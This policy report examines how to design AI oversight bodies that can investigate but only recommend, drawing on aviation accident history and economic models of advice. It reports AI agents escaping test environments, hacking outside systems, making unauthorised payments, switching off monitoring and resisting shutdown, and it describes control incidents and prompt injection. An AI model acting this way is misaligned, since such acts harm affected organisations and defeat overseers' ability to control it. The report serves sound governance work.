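# Oversight bodies that can investigate but only recommend: how to design them for AI developers and AI regulators

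## What these bodies are and who now oversees AI

In July 1989 a United Airlines jet crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than a hundred people, including a boy under two who had no seat of his own. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents and can demand records from the companies involved, recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require a proper restraint for every small child. The FAA, which makes and enforces the safety rules for US airlines, rejected the recommendation, and a child under two may still fly on an adult's lap.

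The FAA argued that some families would drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and that driving is more dangerous than flying. The NTSB disagreed and kept repeating its recommendation. It could not impose the rule, but it could publish its evidence and reasoning even if the FAA objected. Many countries separate investigation from regulation in this way for air, rail and sea accidents. In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed doing the same for artificial intelligence, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems.

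### The basic terms

In this report, an oversight body is a public body, such as the NTSB, that can compel evidence and publish its findings but can only recommend changes. Officials and journalists often use "oversight" for regulators too, which blurs the distinction that the design of these bodies depends on. A technical regulator is the agency with the legal authority and specialist staff to set and enforce safety rules in a field, as the FAA does for aviation. A developer is a company that trains or operates advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

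A recommendation is a published, non-binding statement of what a named recipient should change and why. Naming the recipient means an identifiable office has to decide how to respond, and the reasons give that office something specific to contest. Publication lets others see the decision.

### A ladder of powers

Public bodies differ in what they can make others do after an inquiry. The weakest power is to publish findings without asking anyone in particular to act on them. A stronger one is to recommend changes to a particular recipient. Some bodies can also require the recipient to reply, usually by a deadline and with reasons for any refusal. Others can suspend an activity while a danger lasts, as when a US mine inspector orders miners out of a shaft. The strongest power is to order a lasting change and punish those who disobey.

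A body's access to evidence is separate from its place on this ladder. The NTSB can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony, but it cannot ground aircraft. The table shows both features for the kinds of body that people most often confuse.

| Kind of body | How it gets evidence | The most it can do with its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator, such as the NTSB | Subpoena; access to wreckage and company records | Recommend to anyone; oblige the US Department of Transportation to reply |
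| Ombudsman for public services | Legal power to demand files and testimony, usually after a citizen complains | Recommend, and report a refusal to parliament |
| Expert advisory committee | Papers that the regulator or applicant supplies | Recommend, usually on the question put to it |
| Public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office | Statutory right to government records | Recommend; oblige federal agencies to reply |
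| Auditor hired by a company | Whatever the contract allows | Report to the client |
| Technical regulator, such as the FAA | Inspections, mandatory reports, subpoena | Suspend and order |

Real institutions do not always fit one category. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, can bind a firm to its decision once the customer accepts it. An expert advisory committee resembles an oversight body in that a regulator can ignore its advice, but it cannot investigate, because it works from the file it receives and cannot look for what is missing. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit insufficient.

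Accounting and testing firms that audit companies differ most from the other bodies. They work under a contract with the company they examine, which may keep the report private, whereas a public auditor has a right of access and publishes its reports. Much of the current US oversight of AI depends on these hired auditors.

### Watching the developer, and watching the regulator

An oversight body examines both the developer and the regulator's supervision of the developer, and the two tasks are closely connected. In aviation, for example, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the NTSB examined both Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to a fault and the procedure that the regulator, the FAA, used to accept such assumptions. It then sent its recommendations to the FAA. If the FAA had been the only investigator, it would have had to judge its own earlier approval.

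This arrangement needs all three parties. In a field without a technical regulator, an oversight body can still question developers, but no one is in place to turn its advice into a rule that binds other companies too. So it matters a good deal which of these roles are filled for AI, and the answer differs sharply between Europe and the United States.

### The European Union

The EU's technical regulator for advanced AI is the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers put the Office at the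 top of the ladder of oversight powers. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to risks.

The Commission has so far used the milder of these powers. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The early requests concerned companies' use of outside experts to test their models and their monitoring of models already on the market, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon in November (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November how many escapes there had been, which models were responsible, and which incidents had taken place in Europe.

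Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the Commission approached Anthropic and OpenAI in October. The sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. One legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts some research activity, and the escapes happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment in internal research.

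Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Virkkunen said that they had done so, but acknowledged that the Commission still had no overall picture, partly because developers do not always know what their own agents are doing. ECO also quotes her as saying that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission can investigate the developers' side of this, but an outside investigator would be better placed to judge whether the Commission's own reporting rules and follow-up were good enough.

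### The United States: voluntary commitments and a task force

No US federal agency has the AI Office's job. The closest in expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates models and writes voluntary guidance. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. As FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026, Congress has never formally authorised it. The draft bill would formally authorise the centre, along with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but companies would still be free to ignore its guidelines.

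Also in June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Submission is voluntary, but in the same month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department rescinded the controls before July but reserved the right to revisit the matter, and lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. So the federal government can sometimes, in effect, give developers orders, using a trade power that Congress did not write for supervising AI safety.

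The main federal instrument since the autumn is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI.) National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
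- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. It has no penalties and no supervising agency, and it leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories conceded only that turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time". On the ladder, the accord's external auditor is the hired kind. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publication. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in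 shift toward stronger safety measures*, still saw a real change of position, since administration officials had until then been suspicious of the likely evaluators, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

The accord gained deadlines after administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor in place and to announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to meet minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance. Nobody can say how well the accord works until the first deadline passes.

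The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day term ends in mid-February 2027. At that first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules.

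Clayton has described the government's role in stronger terms. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes his view that Americans want a "cop on the beat" and his account of telling Anthropic to help the bodies affected after its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. But officials who telephone a company have influence, not a legal power. The Force submits its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* explained, and its reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, a duty the EU already imposes. By its meeting of 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the Force was working on national standards for developers'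 incident reports.

The Force currently most resembles an advisory committee of serving officials. It answers to the president, whose own AI policy is one of the things an independent body would examine. The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, which coordinates prosecutions and civil cases, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. The task force's stated purpose covers unlawful misuse of AI and the protection of American technology, but not finding the causes of accidents.

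### The states and the United Kingdom

Most binding American rules on AI come from the states. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. California has since added a process for validating AI auditors. Illinois requires safety audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports, and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to handle them.

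An oversight body could examine how well state offices handle the incident reports they receive under these laws. The laws' future depends partly on Congress. The June draft of the federal bill would have set aside state laws on model development for three years. By December its Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, was reworking the later version, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

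The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, often before release, and publishes much of what it learns. It needs developers' consent for access and cannot order them to change anything. Although it is not a regulator or investigator itself, its testing makes it a strong source of technical evidence for a future one.

### No investigator for AI yet

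As of early December 2026, the EU, the UK and the United States each lack an AI-specific body that can compel evidence, publish its findings and recommend changes, and there is no sign of one operating elsewhere. General investigators can examine some uses of AI. The NTSB investigated the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, but its remit is transport, which would not cover an AI agent breaking into a company's servers.

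SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that developers largely investigate such cases themselves, which critics say is a conflict of interest. The record of the past summer supports the critics, at least on timing. CNA noted that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

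Two bills would change this. Senator Edward Markey's would create an independent board with subpoena power, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced on 18 November, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps defend government and essential networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board would look for root causes and recommend preventive measures. Each investigation would need the votes of a majority of its members. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority and would not assign civil or criminal liability.

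Neither bill is law, and both lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised many investigations of technology companies. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues describe it as a planned rapid-response group whose members will ask their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions, and report to Congress. A caucus has no subpoena power of its own, so it will rely on what those contacts choose to tell it.

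## Deciding whether advice without orders is enough

A legislature that sets up an investigator for AI has to decide whether the new body should also have the power to give orders. The choice is hard to undo. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) lists "investigator" among four roles that a new government institution for AI could take, and warns that such institutions are difficult to change once they exist. Many countries do not let their air accident investigators give orders, but their reasons only partly apply to AI.

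### The case for separating investigation from command

A regulator that investigates an accident is often judging its own work, as the FAA would have been after the 737 MAX crashes, and an honest report may embarrass the people who write it. Even staff who act in good faith tend to accept assumptions they accepted before. The US Congress acted on this argument in 1974, when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. The EU's AI Office would face the same problem if a model it had evaluated later caused harm.

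Another reason to withhold the power to punish is that witnesses are safer talking to an investigator who cannot fine or suspend anyone. An engineer who knows that her answer could cost her employer 3% of its worldwide turnover will probably answer through a lawyer. Candour matters because causes often lie in things that people knew but never wrote down, such as an alarm that everyone had learned to ignore. But witnesses also fear their employers, prosecutors and people who might sue them, all of whom can read a published report. The FAA, which can open its own enforcement cases, usually takes part in NTSB investigations. Separating investigation from punishment therefore encourages candour only if the law also protects what witnesses say. The size of the effect is hard to know, since nobody can run the same inquiry both with and without the power to punish.

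Separation also leaves one agency answerable for each technical decision. If the NTSB and the FAA could both issue orders about the same part, an airline might receive two incompatible instructions, and each agency could blame the other for the result. Separation also gives the investigator some freedom. The NTSB could ask for a restraint for every small child because the FAA, as the rule-maker, had to consider the families who would drive instead of fly. An investigator with the power to issue orders would need cost estimates, hearings and a record that could survive in court, so it would probably ask for less and take longer to ask.

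### The case against it

The recipient can ignore the advice, sometimes with fatal results. In June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and managed to land. Within weeks the NTSB recommended changing the lock so that the handle could not close unless the door had latched, and adding vents to the cabin floor so that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would not make the floor collapse. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

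Separating the investigators from the regulator can also leave nobody clearly to blame. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls this the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what, and an organisation's conduct ends up as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An advisory body adds more people to the process. The regulator can put off a decision by saying it is waiting for the investigators' report, after the next accident the investigators can say they gave the right advice, and both may be telling the truth.

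Some researchers would therefore keep the powers together. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for supervisors, who are regulatory staff that can demand information from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and have wide discretion over what to do with it. It would reserve supervision for fields where no other form of regulation can work and where the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion. It counts frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) as one of those fields. It also acknowledges that supervisors can hold real power with limited accountability, which is a reason to have an oversight body as well, to check from outside the agency how supervisors use their discretion.

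### Why a regulator discounts advice it cannot check

Even a regulator that listens has reason to doubt an adviser whose goals differ from its own. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such an adviser can convey.

Suppose the size of a risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The regulator chooses how strict a safety measure to impose and wants the strictness to equal the risk. The adviser wants it to exceed the risk by b, as an oversight body might well want, since it does not pay for the measures it recommends. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the measure chosen and the one it wanted, so a large error is much worse than a small one. Economists call the adviser's message cheap talk because sending it does not itself add to the adviser's loss and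 the regulator cannot check it.

Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If the regulator believed every number, an adviser who saw a risk of 0.40 and had a b of 0.05 would report 0.45. The regulator would learn to subtract the difference, and the adviser would start adding more. Reports in rough bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high", can last.

The line between two bands must fall where the adviser is indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise it would gain by sending the wrong one. Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that each band must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest band has width w, the total width of N bands is Nw + 2N(N−1)b. This total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

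At b = 0.05, three bands fit but four do not, because the expression comes to 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. The cut-offs are at 0.133 and 0.467. The regulator responds to each message with the middle of its band, which gives measures of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. The top band covers more than half the scale, so the most serious warnings are the least precise. A risk of 0.5 and a risk of 0.95 lead to the same measure. At b = 0.25 or more, not even two bands fit, so the regulator learns nothing from unsupported advice.

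A developer describing its own model usually wants weaker measures than the regulator does, so "low risk" is instead the message that covers more than half the scale.

### Proof changes the result

A regulator whose investigators know more than it does could let them decide instead of asking for their advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that handing control to a better-informed party is better for the decision maker than asking for advice, unless the conflict between them is large compared with the decision maker's own uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off. The table compares advice with delegation in the example above, using Jain and Roy's formula for the losses from advice and b squared for the loss when the adviser decides.

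| Gap between the two sides (b) | Most messages possible | Regulator's average loss if it takes advice | Regulator's average loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In this example, whenever advice conveys any information, the regulator would do better to let the adviser decide. This is a serious argument against a body that can only recommend, but it applies mainly to decisions of degree, such as how much testing to require. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to ground a fleet or withdraw a model, *Accept or Reject* finds that advice leads to the same outcome as letting the adviser decide, provided the decision maker has no information of its own.

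But both columns assume that the adviser can only assert things. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in separate 1981 papers, in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it discloses. Grossman's paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied the idea to sellers who know their products' quality. The seller of the best product gains by proving its quality. Buyers then assume that any silent seller has something worse, so the seller of the next best product gains by proving its quality too, and so on until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

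Suppose the adviser in the earlier example can prove what it knows. If the risk is 0.9, the regulator chooses a measure of 0.9 instead of the 0.733 it would have chosen after hearing only "high". If the risk is 0.5, proof prevents the overreaction that "high" would have caused. The regulator's loss falls to zero at every value of b, which is better than either column of the table, and the regulator still makes the decision. This is the best theoretical reason for giving a body strong powers of investigation and no power to command. A regulator will believe server logs that record each step an AI agent took, or a test result that a company had seen before release, whatever it thinks of the investigator's motives.

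Unlike Grossman's sellers, developers may not disclose such evidence themselves. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) suggests why with the example of a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The buyer has to wonder what the salesman left off the chart. Silence counts against a seller only when the buyer is sure that the seller has something to disclose, and a regulator often cannot be sure of this, because AI developers do not always know what their own agents have done. A silent company may be hiding a failure or may never have looked for one. A subpoena avoids this problem because it can reach the logs whether or not anyone at the company has read them.

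Investigators can prove what an agent did and what its operators knew, but they cannot prove in the same way how likely it is to happen again or whether a remedy is worth its cost. On those questions, a recommendation still rests partly on claims the regulator cannot verify, so the regulator will probably discount it.

### Where the models mislead

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that human advisers in laboratory experiments say less as interests diverge, but often reveal more than the theory of cheap talk predicts. The paper found the same tendency, in a stronger form, in eight language models acting as advisers. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96 when the theory allowed 0.18 to 0.53. They mostly reported the true number plus their bias, b. A regulator that knows b can subtract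 it, so a consistent exaggerator may be a useful adviser.

The basic model also assumes that the adviser already has its knowledge, whereas an oversight body has to spend money and staff time to learn anything. This may make its reports more complete. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) argues that an adviser would save money by not looking for details it planned to withhold, so it will tend to report in full what it does find. But such a body might investigate too shallowly, and readers of its report could not easily tell.

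Regulators also have information of their own, and *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a decision maker's private information can make an adviser's messages less informative. Jain and Roy point out that, however little the two sides disagree, one possible outcome of cheap talk is always that the adviser's messages mean nothing and the decision maker ignores them. They expect people to settle on the most informative outcome because both sides prefer it. In practice, a body can also build a reputation by publishing sound reports year after year, which a model of a single conversation leaves out.

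The gap between what the two sides want can also change. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, the manager can convey five distinct messages after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand, though her knowledge of local conditions is the same in both cases. They suggest that treasuries and spending agencies face a similar problem. AI regulators might too. A minister who has just read a glowing forecast of AI's economic benefits will probably want looser rules, while the investigators' view of the danger stays the same. Unsupported warnings would then be least persuasive during a boom, when companies are releasing the most new systems.

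### The missing part of accountability

Evidence can persuade a regulator that is willing to act, but it has less effect on a regulator or company that understands the finding and prefers to do nothing. Bovens's account is more useful here than the economic models. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament, with three stages. First, the actor has to inform the forum about its conduct. The two then debate, and the forum can ask questions and test the answers. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

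An oversight body with subpoena power is well equipped to obtain information. It can also question those involved through interviews and public hearings, and pass judgement in its report. But it cannot impose formal consequences itself. This is a serious gap on Bovens's account, because he thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information.

Bovens nevertheless chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results for the people who complain to them. A consequence can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and it can come from someone other than the investigating body. Ombudsmen and public auditors expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, and then parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency.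 An advisory body's influence therefore depends on the strength of the institutions willing to back it.

In the EU, the AI Office can fine a developer, and the European Parliament can question the Commission about what the Office does. In the United States, the pressure would have to come mainly from Congress, which could call a developer's executives to a hearing, but congressional attention comes and goes. Publishing the report is not enough either. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a substitute for a forum that will examine what is published.

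A new body also adds to what he calls the "problem of many eyes", in which organisations that answer to several forums face several standards of good conduct at once. A large developer may already answer to the AI Office, state officials in California and New York, and federal prosecutors. Another investigator is worth adding only if it can find out things that the others cannot.

### A test of four conditions

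Advice without orders is most likely to be enough when four conditions hold.

- **A recipient able to act.** Someone must have the legal power and the technical means to carry out the recommendation. Without such a recipient, the body has nobody from whom to borrow consequences.
- **Harm that can be repaired.** Investigations begin after something has gone wrong, and the recipient may refuse the first time, as the FAA did with the cargo door. Society has to be able to absorb the harm that happens in the meantime.
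- **Causes that recur.** An explanation of one accident prevents another only if the same fault exists elsewhere or is likely to return.
- **A public that can see a refusal.** A regulator or company that can turn down advice in private pays little for doing so.

The scores below are judgements, and people who know these industries could reasonably move some of them by a step.

| Condition | Aviation | Chemical plants | Frontier AI |
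|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient able to act | Met | Partly met | Partly met in the EU; not met in the US |
| Harm that can be repaired | Mostly met | Partly met | Met for some harms only |
| Causes that recur | Met | Mostly met | Partly met |
| Public that can see a refusal | Met | Partly met | Mostly not met |

Aviation comes close to the ideal conditions for a body that can only recommend. The FAA can order a repair to every aircraft of a type or ground them all. Deaths in a crash are irreversible, but the damage is limited to one flight and the people beneath it, and regulators can stop further flights while engineers look for the fault. Airlines fly hundreds of copies of the same design, so a cause found in one wreck usually matters for many other aircraft. Crashes are front-page news, and reporters notice when the FAA rejects the NTSB's recommendations. Even so, the DC-10 shows that these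 conditions do not guarantee a good response from the regulator.

Chemical plants are a harder case. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks and, like the NTSB, can only recommend. In 2006 it urged the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, to write a general standard for combustible dust. Two years later dust exploded at a sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The regulator began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. It had the authority to act, but making a rule for many industries was slow and contentious, and few people outside those industries followed the argument. Plants vary more than aircraft do, although dust and runaway reactions repeatedly cause accidents. The worst releases can also harm people far outside the plant, as in 1984, when the leak at Bhopal killed thousands.

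For frontier AI, whether the first condition is met depends on where the developer operates and how it distributes its model. The AI Office can act, although its authority over failures during internal research is in doubt, and no US agency has equivalent powers. Developers also have technical controls of their own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found that major providers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. But these controls work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Someone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no one can recall every copy.

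AI harms differ widely in how much can be repaired. Officials can cancel a batch of false visa applications, and a company can rebuild servers that an AI agent has broken into. Nobody could reverse the release of an engineered pathogen that an AI model had helped someone make. A single flaw can recur in many places within days because one model serves millions of users, but the developer may have replaced the model before investigators finish. Outsiders currently cannot see most refusals to follow recommendations, because companies make many of the important decisions internally during testing.

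A body with subpoena power and a duty to publish would improve the last of these scores, and a legal duty to respond would improve it further. Such a body could not create a missing regulator, so the proposed US cyber and AI board would have to direct most of its recommendations to developers or to Congress. For irreversible harms, a government also needs someone who can stop a dangerous activity before the investigators report.

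## Writing the mandate: which events and whose conduct

A body's mandate is the part of its founding law that sets which events it may investigate and whose conduct it may question. The mandate also limits the body's subpoena power, because a company can ask a court to reject a demand that falls outside it. The drafter must decide what triggers an investigation, whether the mandate covers events during training and testing, whether it covers the regulator's own conduct, and who has priority when police or regulators are investigating the same event.

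### Senator Markey's bill

By early September 2026, experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). Later that month, Senator Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board with no more than three members from one party. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators and prosecutors and would not assign legal fault or liability.

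The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. It would also review near misses (hacks that were "narrowly averted"), weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulatory oversight. According to ExecutiveGov, organisations and individuals could report near misses to the board voluntarily and anonymously.

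The two accounts differ on which systems the board covers, and the difference would matter in court. Johnson limits the board to federal systems and critical infrastructure, whereas ExecutiveGov includes non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's wording would let the board investigate a break-in at a small software company, which Johnson's probably would not.

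On either reading the bill is about cybersecurity, so it would miss AI events that involve no hacking. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment or switch off the software that monitors it inside the developer's laboratory, or a model might help someone grow a pathogen. ExecutiveGov's account also mentions only civilian federal systems, which would leave out military ones. The rival ROOT CAUSE Act is similarly limited to cybersecurity. Its board would examine major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

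A narrow mandate has some advantages, since a board of five is unlikely to be expert in both malware and virology, and a cyber board could start work sooner. But Congress would then need another investigator for the other harms, or would have to accept that nobody examines them.

### What opens an investigation

The simplest trigger is an amount of harm. *How Should a Board Select What to Investigate?*, a paper from a workshop at Harvard's Belfer Center on applying the NTSB's methods to cyber incidents, suggests several thresholds: a loss of $20 million, the exposure of 10 million people's personal information, any death, or any disruption of critical infrastructure. These thresholds are fairly objective, so politicians and companies have less room to argue about them.

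They also exclude some serious cases. In 2020 attackers stole the records of 40,000 psychotherapy patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish counselling company, leaked the session notes of 300 of them, and threatened to publish more unless paid a ransom. Far fewer than 10 million patients were affected, but the workshop's text suggests that a board might well want to investigate. A harm threshold also makes investigators wait until the damage has happened and someone has estimated its cost.

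A request from a minister or legislature can start an investigation faster. The US president and the homeland security secretary could both direct cases to the Cyber Safety Review Board, an earlier federal panel on major hacks. But the person making the requests may also decide which events go unexamined. Letting the body open cases on its own initiative avoids this, but requires trusting its judgement. The ROOT CAUSE Act would require its board to publish the criteria it uses to select cases.

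A trigger can also depend on how the AI behaved. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, or if someone stole its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* also lists dangerous capabilities among the reportable matters, so a developer might have to report before anything had gone wrong. The bill would not create an investigator, but an oversight body could use the same list.

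### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave this kind of event an official name, "SI control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

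A control near miss stops short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the law usually treats a computer system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

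The definition leaves out deliberately sabotaged models and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind spot. An organisation whose server an agent breaks into suffers the same damage whoever gave the order. The definition also excludes deliberate misuse, so a body that relied on this trigger alone could not investigate a criminal who used a model to attack a hospital.

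The agencies wrote the definitions for voluntary guidance. If Congress copied them into a statute, company lawyers could easily dispute the meaning of words like "significant" and "implicit". Still, the definitions cover the events that a cyber mandate misses, and developers are already being asked to use them in their records.

### How far the investigation may go

If a body has subpoena power and can investigate a broad range of events, it could disrupt a company over a trivial one. The Institute for Law and AI's September 2026 proposal avoids this by allowing only a narrow set of events to trigger an investigation and limiting each investigation to the incident that triggered it. These limits should also make a bill easier to pass and its subpoenas easier to defend in court.

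GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from the opposite worry, that authorities will not hear about important failures or learn from them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
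- require more reliable ways to identify which agent did something;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

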